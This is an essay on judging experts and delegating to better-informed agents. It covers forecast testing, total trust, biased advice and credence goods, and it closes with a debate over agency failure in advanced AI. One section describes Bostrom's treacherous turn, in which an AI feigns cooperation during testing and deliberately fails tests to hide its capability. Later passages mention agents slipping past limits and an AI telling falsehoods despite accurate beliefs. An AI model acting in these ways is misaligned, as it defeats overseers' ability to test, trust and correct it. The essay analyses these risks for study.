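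Both results depend on one of the experts being informed. According to Foster and Vohra's survey, Olszewski and Sandroni showed that if no expert knows the truth, they can all pass a test designed to select one who does, even without coordinating. Comparing experts therefore gives little protection when they have all learned the same mistakes.

A forecaster who knows nothing might also lack the computing power to pass as an expert. In *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, a 2006 working paper published in *Econometrica* in 2009, Fortnow and Vohra designed a test that treats the outcomes as a number followed by its prime factors. If the factors are correct, the forecaster fails unless the forecasts gave them a probability of at least ε once the number was known. A true expert fails with a probability below ε. But an ignorant forecaster who passed on every sequence could be used to factor any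 number, and most researchers doubt that an ordinary computer can factor large numbers quickly.

Real weather doesn't encode factorisations, so the test is mainly a proof that cheating can be much harder than checking. Calibration tests remain vulnerable, since *Expressible inspections* (2013) reports that fast algorithms exist for cheating on every one of them. Chung, Lui and Pass also prove a negative result, in *Can theories be tested?*, for data generated by an efficient program. A judge who relies on the agent's limited computing power has least protection against the most capable agents. Foster and Vohra advise scepticism when a vastly more complicated forecaster passes a simple test.

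However, many judges don't need to know whether an agent has the true probabilities. An investor may only want to know whether a fund beats the market, and the fund's record can show this if there are enough cases and no hidden risks.

### Good conduct and hidden motives

An agent may also behave well only for as long as it has to. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes a *treacherous turn*, in which an AI system with harmful aims cooperates during testing because that is the best way to get released, and pursues its real aims once nobody can stop it. It might also hide how capable it is by deliberately failing some tests.

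In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, Danaher compares this to an argument about God. Many people think that pointless suffering is evidence against a good and all-powerful God. Sceptical theists reply that humans understand so little that suffering which seems pointless may serve some good they cannot conceive of. Critics object that this reasoning leads to conclusions theists would reject. For example, a sceptical theist who finds an injured child tied to a tree cannot know whether a rescue would prevent some greater good. Critics also argue that if God may have unknown reasons for anything, God may have reasons to lie in scripture.

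Bostrom's argument has a similar structure, because it uses the gap between human and superior minds to deny that people can infer how things are from how they seem. If good behaviour is compatible with any motive, past conduct seems to be no evidence of future conduct. Danaher sees two possible conclusions and does not choose between them. One is that Bostrom's argument is absurd, since it resembles Hume's doubt that past sunrises are any reason to expect another. The other is that the argument is right, and that people should be even more worried than Bostrom is and perhaps stop all AI research.

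The comparison with Hume seems weak. Hume's doubt applies equally to every prediction from past experience, including that the sun will rise tomorrow. A customer can suspect that a restaurant is cleaner on the day of an inspection without sharing that general doubt, because the staff have a reason to clean more when they are being inspected, whereas the sunrise doesn't depend on whether people are watching.

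Past conduct can still teach a judge something about an agent's motives. Good behaviour is uninformative only if a badly motivated agent is just as *likely* to produce it as a well-motivated one, not merely able to. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent has harmful aims, and that such an agent has some chance of giving itself away in each test. After 5,000 tests without a problem, the judge's estimate should be lower than 10%, and how much lower depends on the chance of detection in each test.

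| Chance that a harmful agent gives itself away in each test | Chance that the agent is harmful after 5,000 clean tests |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.07% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6.3% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10.0% |
| None | 10% |

Past conduct is therefore good evidence about an agent that is bad at concealment, but almost no evidence about one that is extremely good at it. This is a reason to take Bostrom's argument seriously when judging a superintelligence, but not to be as suspicious of every computer program.

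Danaher even suggested that IBM's Watson, a question-answering system, might already be hiding its intelligence. In a summary of the paper on the website of the IEET, an institute for technology ethics, Danaher describes a reply by Kaj Sotala. Sotala argued that we can be fairly confident no existing system had reached that point, because we know a lot about how such systems work. Danaher accepted this but doubted that anyone would recognise when a more advanced system began to deceive.

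Sotala's reply relies on evidence about how the agent works, which may be harder for the agent to control than its behaviour. Tests also become more informative if the agent cannot distinguish them from real use, because it then cannot tell when it is safe to misbehave.

Hidden motives distort evidence about an agent's ability less than evidence about its intentions. Although an agent can pretend to be less able than it is, it cannot keep landing aeroplanes in storms unless it can fly. A long and varied record of success can therefore show that an agent is capable, even if the judge cannot tell how it will use that ability.

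## When it is rational to defer to a better-informed agent

A judge who is satisfied that an agent is capable still has to decide how much to leave to it. The easiest case to analyse is when the agent wants exactly what the judge wants, so the only danger is that it is wrong about the facts. The judge here is usually called the *principal*, the economists' word for someone who lets another party choose on their behalf.

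Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, compare full deference to giving someone power of attorney. In their terms, a principal *values* an agent if, for every possible decision, the principal expects to do at least as well by letting the agent choose as by choosing alone. The principal must commit before hearing what the agent thinks.

### Betting on one of two states

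Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) give a small example in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*. The world is in state A or state B, and the principal thinks each is equally likely. The principal must bet on one of them, winning 1 if right and losing 1 if wrong. Without the agent, the principal's expected payoff is 0. The agent is also unsure, but leans towards the truth in both states.

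| | If the state is A | If the state is B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's confidence in A | 80% | 10% |
| Agent's expected payoff from betting on A | 0.6 | −0.8 |
| Agent's expected payoff from betting on B | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| Agent's bet | A | B |
| Principal receives | 1 | 1 |

Delegating therefore raises the expected payoff from 0 to 1. The principal only needs to know that the agent considers the actual state more likely, not which state that is. If the agent instead gave the actual state only a 20% chance every time, it would always bet wrongly and the payoff from delegating would be −1.

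Under Reflection, an older theory of deference, someone who learns an expert's probability should adopt it. That fails here because the agent is 80% confident in A only when the state is A, so a principal who learns of this confidence should be certain of A. The agent cannot draw the same conclusion because it is unsure of its own opinions. Dorst and colleagues call such experts *modest*. An everyday example is a hospital's best-informed doctor who isn't sure of being the best informed.

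Some philosophers have amended Reflection so that people adopt the opinion the expert would hold if told its own opinion. But this version permits deference to the agent that always bets wrongly. If that agent and the principal were both told the agent's opinion, they would both work out the true state and so agree. The principal would still lose every bet by delegating, because the agent bets without that information.

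### Total trust

Dorst and colleagues propose a different condition, *total trust*. A principal totally trusts an agent if, on learning that the agent expects some quantity to be at least *t*, the principal would also expect it to be at least *t*. In symbols, for every quantity *X* and every number *t*,

E_π[*X* | E(*X*) ≥ *t*] ≥ *t*

where E_π is the principal's expectation and E is the agent's. Dorst and colleagues prove that a principal values an agent if and only if the principal totally trusts it.

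Valuing an agent requires total trust. Suppose total trust fails. For example, the principal would expect an investment to return only $80 after learning that the agent expects it to return at least $100. Now let the agent choose between this investment and a sure $90, and suppose the agent's estimates never fall between $90 and $100. (If they could, a sure sum closer to $100 would work.) The agent invests when it expects at least $100 and otherwise takes the $90. The principal expects an average return of only $80 when the agent invests, so it would rather take the $90 every time and therefore does not value the agent.

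Conversely, suppose that total trust holds and that the principal, choosing alone between two options, would pick the second. Let *X* be the value of the first option minus the value of the second. The agent picks the first whenever it expects *X* to be zero or more. If the principal learned that the agent expected this, the principal would expect it too. So when the agent departs from the principal's choice, the principal loses nothing on average.

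The argument is longer for three or more options because the agent then makes several comparisons at once. Suppose that delegating is worse than some fixed option. Dorst and colleagues show how to find an option and a threshold *t* above zero such that, in some states, the agent expects that always taking the option would gain at least *t* over delegating. In all of those states, the agent would choose that option anyway, so the gain is zero. A principal who learned that the agent's estimate was at least *t* would therefore expect a gain of zero, and total trust fails.

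The definition has to cover quantities such as profits as well as the probabilities of claims. Another example has three possible states, and the agent's opinions depend on which one is actual.

| State | Principal's probability | Agent's, if state 1 is actual | Agent's, if state 2 is actual | Agent's, if state 3 is actual | A bet pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 45% | 15% | 30% | 29 |
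| 2 | 56% | 10% | 70% | 10% | −3 |
| 3 | 27% | 45% | 15% | 60% | −13 |
| Expected payoff of the bet | −0.26 | 6.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | |

This principal trusts the agent about every claim. If the principal learned that the agent gives a claim a probability of at least x, the principal would also give it at least x. Yet the agent would accept the bet in every state, and the principal expects to lose from it.

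### Why better forecasts may not be enough

Another of Dorst and colleagues' examples shows that a principal cannot always safely rely on an agent with better forecasting scores. In everyday terms, suppose a landlord thinks there is an 80% chance that a boiler is sound, a 10% chance that its pump is faulty and a 10% chance that its valve is. An inspector always recognises a fault, but when the boiler is sound, the inspector thinks there is only a 60% chance that it is sound and a 20% chance of each fault.

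The landlord should expect the inspector to be much more accurate. The landlord's expected total squared error across the three possibilities is 0.34, while the inspector's is 0.19. Now suppose that a contract costs $30 and pays $100 if there is a fault. The inspector always thinks a fault is at least 40% likely, and so always buys the contract. The landlord thinks a fault is only 20% likely, and so expects always buying to lose $10 on average. The landlord should therefore make this decision without deferring to the inspector.

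Squared error misses this because it is only one way to measure accuracy. Other measures give more weight to errors in the range where a particular decision is close. Dorst and colleagues prove that a principal totally trusts an agent about a quantity exactly when the principal expects the agent's estimate to be at least as accurate on every reasonable measure. A measure is reasonable if people always expect their own estimate to score best on it. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) extends the result to overall accuracy across all quantities.

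Few principals will trust anyone this much. But the landlord might still be right to hire the inspector to make all the decisions about a building, if the gains from spotting real faults outweigh the cost of some unnecessary contracts.

### When the agent wants something else

Rational deference requires more when the agent's values may differ from the principal's. Herrmann and colleagues prove that a principal willing to delegate every decision must expect near-perfect agreement with the agent. If the principal learned the agent's beliefs and values, whatever they were, the principal would have to rank any two acts as the agent does.

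The proof assumes that the agent knows its own beliefs and values, and that the possible decisions are varied enough. Suppose that in some condition the agent would choose one act and the principal, knowing the agent's condition, would choose another. Then there is a decision in which the choice between those acts matters only if the agent is in that condition. Delegating this decision makes the principal worse off on average, because there are no gains in the agent's other conditions to offset the loss. For example, an adviser who earns $50 for selling one fund might choose it even when it is $20 worse for the client, and a client who delegates every possible decision delegates that one too.

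Most people delegate only some decisions, and much less agreement with the agent is enough for that than for delegating all of them. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, a principal can open a box containing −5, 3 or 8, with equal probability, or leave it shut and get nothing. Alone, the principal would open it and get 2 on average. The agent first learns one of the two values that the box does not contain. An agent with the same aims would leave the box shut only if it ruled out 8, so delegating to it would be worth 2.33 on average.

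The agent in the example also has a private interest in the choice. Half the time it gains an extra 4 from opening the box, and half the time it loses 3. It therefore opens some boxes it should leave shut and leaves shut some it should open. Delegating is then worth about 1.92, so the principal does slightly better alone. But if the private interest were always smaller than 1 in either direction, it would never change the agent's choice, and delegating would again be worth 2.33. A conflict of interest that rules out delegating every decision can therefore have no effect on a particular kind of decision.

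An agent may also face different decisions from the principal, which Herrmann and colleagues call its *reach*. They imagine a principal with access to three boxes, worth 2, 0 and −1.67 on average. The principal leaves the third shut and so averages 0.67 a box. An agent with the same beliefs and aims also has access to two better boxes, worth 2.5 and 5, and averages 1.9 over all five. The principal should delegate even though the agent is no better at deciding, and could pay the agent up to about 1.2 a box.

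Delegation can also turn out worse when the agent can do things its principal cannot. Herrmann and colleagues mention automated negotiations with stakes that people would not otherwise face, and methods of manipulation that people do not have. Even if a principal would trust an agent with today's decisions, they may have no reason to trust it with the new decisions its abilities would create.

### Replacing one's reasons or adding to them

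Someone who asks an expert for an opinion but makes the decision themselves has to decide whether their own reasons should still count. The philosophers Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski argue that an authority's opinion should replace those reasons. If the authority is right more often, anyone who mixes in their own view will be right less often than someone who just follows the authority.

Suppose an expert is right about yes-or-no questions 90% of the time and a layperson 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 34% of questions, and the expert is right in about 79% of those cases. A layperson who always defers to the expert is right 90% of the time, but this falls to 85% if they stick to their own view in a quarter of the disagreements.

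So Raz and Zagzebski have a good case for adopting the expert's answer. But the layperson's own view still matters for how confident to be in it. The expert's answer is about 95% likely to be right when the two agree, and 79% when they disagree. If an operation is worth having only when the diagnosis is at least 85% certain, a patient should have it only if their own view agrees with the diagnosis. A patient who ignored their own view would be 90% confident either way and would always have the operation.

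*Local Trust*, an essay based on the work of Dorst and colleagues, describes a listener who thinks there is a 40% chance of rain before hearing a weather forecast. If the forecaster says 75%, the listener moves to 70%, because the forecaster is slightly overconfident at that level. If the listener learns only that the forecast is 75% or higher, which includes days when the forecaster is certain of rain, the listener moves to 75%.

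Suppose a bet wins $28 if it rains and loses $72 if it doesn't. The listener alone would refuse it. The forecaster would accept it whenever the forecast was 75% or higher. The listener should expect those bets to make $3 each on average, so delegating is better than ignoring the forecaster. But someone who would rather delegate than decide alone may still be able to improve on the forecaster's decisions. When the forecast is exactly 75%, the chance of rain is only 70% and the bet loses $2 on average, so the listener would do better still by hearing the forecast first and refusing on those days.

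If an expert has already taken a layperson's reasons into account, the layperson has nothing to add and is right to replace those reasons with the expert's judgment. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, worries that people will too readily assume AI systems have taken their reasons into account, because the systems succeed so often. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argues that people brought up to trust a corrupt authority would have no way to discover their mistake if they set aside all their own reasons. Lange adds that an AI system may give a doctor a diagnosis without any reasons, so a doctor who gives up their own medical reasoning has no other reasoning to replace it.

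Lange therefore argues that people should add a reliable AI system's output to their own reasons. They should normally defer to it, but hold back if any of the following is true:

- The question lies outside the area in which the system has been shown to work.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A person or another system of similar reliability disagrees.
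- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

In practice this is close to replacement, since the user follows the system unless one of the exceptions applies. The main difference is that the user has to keep thinking to notice an exception, and Lange hopes this will also stop experts from losing their skills.

The last exception is the hardest to apply. A patient who knows of an allergy missing from the records should speak up, but a patient with a pet theory about the illness will also think the system failed to consider it. Overruling the system helps only when the patient is more accurate, so it is usually safer to give the system the new information and ask again.

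In Lange's view, few AI systems in 2025 met the conditions for this kind of deference. The closest were specialised tools, such as medical imaging systems that had passed clinical trials and gave doctors a way to question odd results.

### Deferring to a superintelligence

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that we should defer to a superintelligence's opinion whenever feasible, because its beliefs would probably be more likely than ours to be true on most topics. The EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference* presents this as a rule of thumb.

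The boiler example shows that greater accuracy does not guarantee better decisions. But this problem shrinks as the agent improves, and it would hardly matter if the agent were almost always nearly certain of the truth. A bigger problem is that Bostrom's argument concerns what a superintelligence believes, while people would have only what it told them. The deceptive system he describes elsewhere in the book could have accurate beliefs and still tell people falsehoods.

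Bostrom also suggests leaving part of the choice of an AI's values to the superintelligence, since people may not know what they really want. This makes it harder to check that the agent and the principal want the same thing. If people misunderstand their own interests, they can't tell whether an unwelcome recommendation corrects their mistake or serves some other aim.

The philosophers Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman have a different worry, which would apply even to a perfectly reliable AI system. They follow Aristotle in thinking that people live well partly by exercising practical judgment, an ability people keep only by using it. A judge who follows a sentencing algorithm may hand down fairer sentences but gradually lose the ability to judge.

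The *principle of epistemic heed* is meant to keep the benefits of both deference and independent reasoning. It holds that people should reason for themselves as far as they can, while paying careful attention to what a superintelligence advises. They would form their own view, compare it with the advice, try to understand why the two differ, and then decide. One objection is that this wastes effort if the advice is right. Defenders of the principle reply that the effort can have its own value, just as people walk to places they could drive to because they want the exercise.

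That is a good reason to work through a problem before looking at the answer, but it doesn't settle what people should do if they still disagree with the answer. If they always accept it in the end, they are deferring, though they get some practice first. If they sometimes follow their own view, they will make more mistakes, and with a superintelligence nearly every disagreement could be a human mistake. This might be acceptable when choosing a career, where people may care about making the choice themselves, but if a surgeon did it for practice, the patient would suffer from the extra mistakes.

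### Where the trust comes from

The theorems about total trust connect what a principal believes about an agent with what the principal should be willing to delegate. They don't show whether those beliefs are reasonable. A cult member may totally trust the cult's leader and, given that trust, be rational to hand over every decision. In the two-state example, a principal who thinks the agent leans towards the truth will expect to win 1 from every bet, but will lose 1 each time if the agent actually leans away from it.

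Total trust also covers every quantity, including many that nobody will ever measure, so a track record alone cannot justify it. The principal needs some idea of why the agent succeeds, and a less capable principal may not have one.

Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a principal who faces similar decisions many times could sometimes delegate and sometimes decide alone, and gradually settle on whichever works better. In their simulations, a standard learning method tended to find the better policy, but this can take a long time. In the example of the box containing −5, 3 or 8, delegating to an agent with the same aims is worth 2.33 and deciding alone is worth 2. By the standards used earlier for testing a track record, the principal would need about 3,900 boxes with each approach to detect the difference. Herrmann and colleagues accept that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes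 rise. It also cannot help with a decision that people can make only once.

Trust is much easier to earn on a narrow subject. The forecaster in *Local Trust* always gives one of four chances of rain: 0%, 25%, 75% or 100%. To decide whether to delegate bets on rain to the forecaster, a listener needs to know how often each forecast comes up and how often rain follows it. A few years of records would give good estimates of both, and the listener could use them without understanding meteorology. But the records are a guide to future forecasts only if the forecaster has no reason to start distorting its forecasts. A forecaster who gains when people bet on rain would have a reason to overstate the chance of it.

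## Delegating to an expert whose interests differ

Many experts know more than their clients but want something slightly different. For example, a forecaster who earns a commission on every bet may know more about the weather than any of the gamblers. Herrmann and colleagues showed that a principal should not hand such an expert every possible decision. But for one kind of decision, the principal can decide alone, ask for advice or let the expert choose, and economists have worked out when each is best.

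In 1976 Michael Jensen and William Meckling used the term *agency costs* for what a principal loses by relying on an agent with different interests or information. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), these costs include the principal's spending on monitoring, the agent's spending on assurances of good conduct, and the value lost because the agent still makes different decisions than the principal would have. A principal who gives an agent more freedom saves on monitoring but risks losing more from bad decisions.

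### How much biased advice can convey

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model of biased advice. Suppose a town is building a flood wall. The town's ideal height is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 metre, and only an engineer knows it. The engineer's ideal height is always 0.1 metres higher. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the wall's actual height and that side's ideal height. The engineer can say anything without penalty, and the town cannot check it, but the town knows about the bias.

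If the town decides alone, it builds to 0.5 metres. Its average loss is then 1/12, or about 0.083, which is the average squared distance between 0.5 and a number drawn evenly from 0 to 1.

The engineer cannot credibly report the exact height. If the town believed the report, the engineer would add 0.1 to every figure. If the town then subtracted 0.1, the engineer would add 0.2, and so on. But a vaguer message can be credible, as a lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare explains:

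1. Suppose the engineer says only "low" or "high", meaning that the right height is below or above some threshold *c*.
2. After "low", the town builds to the middle of the lower range, *c*/2. After "high", it builds to the middle of the upper range, (1 + *c*)/2.
3. When the right height is exactly *c*, the engineer wants *c* + 0.1. The two walls on offer must then be equally good for the engineer, who would otherwise misreport heights close to the threshold. So *c* + 0.1 must lie halfway between them, at *c*/2 + 1/4.
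4. Solving this gives *c* = 0.3.

The town therefore builds to 0.15 or 0.65 metres. If the right height is 0.25, the engineer wants 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, and so honestly says "low". The average loss within a range of length *L* is *L*²/12, and the right height falls in that range with probability *L*. The town's average loss with advice is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031.

If the town lets the engineer choose, every wall is exactly 0.1 metres too high, and the town's loss is 0.1² = 0.010, a third of its loss under the best advice. The engineer also prefers full delegation. When the town acts on advice, it allows for the engineer's bias, so the walls are no higher on average than it wants, and they are also less accurate.

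A less biased engineer could say more. With several possible messages, each range must be longer than the one below it by four times the bias. At a bias of 0.1, three ranges would need more than 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 metres, so they don't fit. In general, *k* messages are possible only if the bias is below 1/(2*k*(*k* − 1)). Above a bias of 1/4, the engineer can't credibly say anything. Crawford and Sobel proved that credible advice takes this form in a much wider class of cases. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected errors in the proof but confirmed the theorem.)

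Advice can also fail when the engineer's bias is small. If the town ignores whatever the engineer says, the engineer has no reason to say anything informative, and then the town is right to ignore the advice.

### When handing over the decision pays

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that a principal does better by delegating to a better-informed agent than by asking for advice, as long as the conflict of interest isn't too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. In the flood-wall model, delegation beats advice whenever the engineer can credibly communicate any information. With two messages, the average loss is 1/48 + *b*² from advice and *b*² from delegation, where *b* is the engineer's bias.

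The table gives the town's average loss for engineers with different biases. The last column gives the loss when the town lets the engineer choose any height up to 1 − *b*.

| Engineer's bias | Town decides alone | Best advice | Full delegation | Delegation with a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
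| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

Full delegation stops being worthwhile when *b*² reaches 1/12, at a bias of about 0.29. This threshold is lower when the town knows more. If the town already knew the right height to within a range of 0.3 metres, it would lose 0.3²/12 = 0.0075 by building to the middle of that range. Delegating to the engineer with a bias of 0.1 would lose 0.1² = 0.01, so the town should not delegate even to that engineer.

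A limit helps because an unrestricted engineer would sometimes build to 1.1 metres, higher than the town could ever need. Liang's *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* gives the best limit as 1 − *b*, where *b* is the engineer's bias. With this limit, the town does better by delegating than by deciding alone whenever the bias is below 0.5. To set the limit, the town needs to know the engineer's bias but nothing about the particular site.

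Liang also considers a principal who can reach the expert only through an intermediary. If the town's official wants walls 0.1 metres lower than the town does, the official will limit the engineer to 0.7 metres instead of 0.9, and the town's loss rises from about 0.009 to 0.015. An official whose preferences lie between the town's and the engineer's does not increase the town's loss, because the town can impose its own limit on both.

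The town also has to keep its promise not to interfere. When the engineer proposes 0.6 metres, the town can work out that the right height is 0.5 and will be tempted to build that instead. An engineer who expects this will start exaggerating again. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) points out that in this kind of model, any difference in preferences or beliefs gives the principal a reason to override the expert. According to Dessein, even keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off, unless the conflict of interest is extreme.

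This advantage of delegation depends on the principal having a range of actions to choose from. *Accept or Reject* finds that for yes-or-no decisions, advice can lead to the same outcome as delegation. Suppose a project is worth *t* − 0.5 to a company and *t* − 0.4 to its adviser, with *t* again spread evenly between 0 and 1. The adviser recommends the project whenever *t* is above 0.4. After a recommendation, *t* averages 0.7 and the company should accept. Without one, *t* averages 0.2 and the company should refuse. The company therefore follows the adviser every time, so the outcome is the same as if it had delegated the decision.

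Advice can be better than delegation if the expert chooses what to learn. In Deimen and Szalay (2017), the expert can study what is best for the expert, what is best for the principal, or some of each. An expert who will make the decision studies only what is best for the expert, but one who has to persuade the principal may learn things that are equally useful to both, because the principal discounts advice based on anything else. *Informational control and organizational design* reports that Dessein's result also reverses when the principal can limit how precisely the expert learns the facts.

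### Authority in name only

Few organisations give up a decision as completely as the model requires. More often, a board or minister keeps the right to decide but approves nearly everything subordinates propose. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls the right to decide *formal authority* and effective control over the decision *real authority*. A principal who knows little about the options will approve a subordinate's proposal for fear of choosing something worse. The subordinate then has real authority, even though the principal could overrule any proposal.

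Overruling people also affects how hard they work. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the agent must work to find a good project, and that work is wasted if the principal picks something else. Suppose a manager's favourite project is worth $100,000 to the company and an engineer's favourite is worth $80,000 on average. The manager learns enough to choose independently with probability *E*, and otherwise approves whatever the engineer proposes. Under a simple assumption about how much the engineer dislikes effort, the engineer finds a project with probability 1 − *E*. The company can then expect 100*E* + 80(1 − *E*)² thousand dollars.

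A manager who never investigates gets $80,000, because the engineer always finds a project. A manager who is well informed 40% of the time gets only about $69,000. Even if investigating takes no time, a manager has to be well informed more than 75% of the time to do better than one who never investigates. This is one reason Aghion and Tirole think a good organisation keeps its managers somewhat overloaded.

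Closer checking by the manager does make the engineer behave better when both know in advance what counts as misconduct, as with theft. A judge who checks for specific abuses may therefore do good, while one who keeps replacing the expert's choices with half-informed ones may not.

Subordinates may also withhold information if a better-informed principal would overrule them. Aghion and Tirole find that when interests differ widely, an agent with formal authority tells the principal more than a subordinate would. They also find that principals should keep the decisions they know well and delegate those that matter more to the agent than to themselves.

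A middle option is to let the agent go ahead without permission while the principal keeps the power to stop the work later. Because stopping it has drawbacks for the principal, the principal will step in only when the loss from letting it continue is large. The agent therefore has more reason to take the initiative than if every step needed approval, but the arrangement suits only reversible decisions.

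### Services that buyers can't assess

So far the principal has known how biased the agent is, but a dentist's patient usually doesn't. Dentistry is a *credence good*, a service whose quality or necessity the buyer can't assess even after receiving it. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, contrasts such goods with wine, whose quality the buyer discovers by drinking it. A patient with a filling and no toothache can't tell whether the filling fixed a problem or was never needed. The seller can do too much work, do too little, or charge for work that wasn't done.

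Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017), in *Health Services as Credence Goods*, sent a test patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists, and about 28% recommended treatment anyway. The dentists were Swiss and the unnecessary treatment was fillings, according to *28% of Swiss dentists recommend unnecessary fillings* (The Journalist's Resource). Dentists who could offer an earlier appointment, and so were presumably less busy, recommended unnecessary treatment more often. This suggests that money was part of the reason, since honest mistakes shouldn't depend on how busy a dentist is, though worse dentists may also attract fewer patients. The later version of *Health Services as Credence Goods* reports that, in standard visits, the patient received fewer unnecessary recommendations when presenting as someone of higher social status.

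Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2013), in *What Drives Taxi Drivers?*, ran a similar experiment in Athens, varying how much passengers seemed to know and earn. Drivers took passengers who seemed not to know the best route on significantly longer detours. Passengers who seemed not to know the local tariffs were about 15 percentage points more likely to get a manipulated bill. So drivers tended to cheat passengers on whatever they seemed unable to check. Apparent income made no difference.

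Cheating also increases when the customer has less reason to object. In Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and Sutter's *Second-Degree Moral Hazard in a Real-World Credence Goods Market*, passengers who mentioned that an employer would reimburse the fare were about 13% more likely to be overcharged than those who didn't.

Patients can protect themselves by getting a second opinion. Two dentists picked at random from the 180 would both have recommended unnecessary treatment about 8% of the time. The second dentist also has less reason to exaggerate if they know they won't be doing the work. But a patient who has treatment only when both dentists agree will miss more of the treatment they need. If each dentist independently overlooks 10% of real cavities, 19% will go untreated.

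Separating diagnosis from treatment applies that idea from the start. Mimra, Rasch and Waibel (2013), in *Price competition and reputation in credence goods markets*, point out that experts have scope for fraud because the same person provides both. An examiner who earns the same fee whatever the diagnosis gains nothing by inventing a cavity. If an unnecessary filling costs $200, a healthy patient facing the 28% rate can expect to waste $56, so an honest and accurate examiner is worth hiring only for less than that. The separation fails if a dentist pays the examiner for referrals, because the examiner then also profits from unnecessary treatment.

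Making sellers liable for failing to fix a customer's problem protects customers mainly against too little treatment. A mechanic who must redo a failed repair for free has a good reason to do it properly, but can also meet that obligation by replacing the whole engine when a smaller repair would work. Liability also requires the customer to notice the failure and connect it with the repair. This is easier with a car that won't start than with financial advice that leaves someone slightly poorer in twenty years.

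Market pressure is a less reliable check on experts than it sounds. In Mimra and colleagues' laboratory markets, sellers committed significantly more fraud when they competed on price than when prices were fixed, even though they could build reputations. Competition pushed prices down, which left sellers less room to compete on quality. In a study of car repairs, Rasch and Waibel found that garages have more incentive to overcharge when they are in financial trouble or care little about their reputation.

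### The dispute over smarter agents

None of these experiments varied how intelligent the expert was. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson argued that research on agency gives little reason to think greater intelligence makes these problems worse. He was responding to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had described a future in which AI systems pursue easily measured goals, such as profits or few complaints, and people gradually lose control.

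Hanson accepts that agents often earn an *agency rent*, the extra they get because their principals cannot see everything. But if an agent does twice as much for a principal, the agent's rents and the principal's losses plausibly also roughly double, and the principal still gains overall. Economists have found that agency problems get worse when agents can hide more, when results are noisier, and when agents are harder to replace or can coordinate more easily. They have not found that smarter agents make these problems worse, other things being equal. Most of their models already assume perfectly rational agents, and the losses are usually modest.

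Hanson gives the example of a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs ministers. It is far from obvious that the child does worse by choosing more capable ministers, and Hanson suspects the child does better.

The flood-wall model supports Hanson on this point. Suppose the town can choose between two engineers. The first has a bias of 0.1 and makes estimates with an average squared error of 0.04, while the second has a bias of 0.2 but is perfectly informed. The town loses 0.1² + 0.04 = 0.05 by delegating to the first and 0.2² = 0.04 by delegating to the second. It should pick the second, more capable engineer, even though that engineer's interests differ more from its own.

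In 2020 Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson replied that Hanson was drawing conclusions from models of a different situation. After a long search and conversations with several economists who study contracts, they found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. When economists give the two sides different abilities, the principal is usually the cleverer one, such as a firm that exploits its customers' mistakes. Carlier and Davidson also called the models brittle, because small changes in the assumptions can lead to very different results. In most models, the principal also knows every action open to the agent, so the agent cannot do something harmful that nobody had thought of.

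Hanson answered that the same complaint applies to any theory, since every theory rests on assumptions that may be wrong. Human principals also often don't know what their agents might do. If models that ignore this failed to explain real relationships, economists would have had plenty of reason to build better ones. In Hanson's view, anyone who thinks AI is radically different has to argue for it.

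Hanson is right that uncertainty about the models is not evidence of disaster. But researchers have rarely studied principals weaker than their agents, so the literature can't show that such principals are safe either. Assuming that agents are perfectly rational doesn't solve this problem, because an agent with three permitted actions can do harm only through those three, however well it reasons.

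Stuart Armstrong, another critic, answered the example of the child ruler with two child kings who lost their thrones. Edward V of England was twelve when Richard, the uncle appointed to protect him, took the throne, and Edward was probably murdered. Athitayawong, a ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, was deposed by his chief minister after 36 days. Armstrong argued that modern agents usually behave better because courts and rivals restrain them, so Hanson's conclusion depends on institutions being able to restrain AI systems too. But ministers and generals have also deposed many adult rulers, so Armstrong would need evidence that child rulers lost power more often than adults to show that the gap in ability matters.

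The flood-wall model also shows why enforcement matters. With a bias of 0.3, the town loses 0.054 if it delegates with a limit and 0.083 if it decides alone. But if the engineer finds a way round the limit, the loss is 0.090, and a town that relied on the limit would have done better deciding alone. Greater capability helps the town by making the engineer's estimates more accurate, but it can also harm the town by letting the engineer escape the limit. Most of the models that Hanson cites include only the first effect.

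Carlier and Davidson thought contracts would probably hold while AI systems were about as intelligent as people, or if other powerful AI systems enforced the contracts. They also expected people to stop using systems that couldn't be held to an agreement. That expectation seems optimistic if the first serious breach can't be undone, or if the people who benefit from a system aren't the ones it harms.

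### Whether AI agents have interests of their own

All these models assume that the agent has interests of its own. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that an AI agent has none, so it won't slack off or build an empire as a human manager might. But nobody can write down the principal's aims completely, and the agent may act on information the principal would have rejected, such as a claim on a seller's website.

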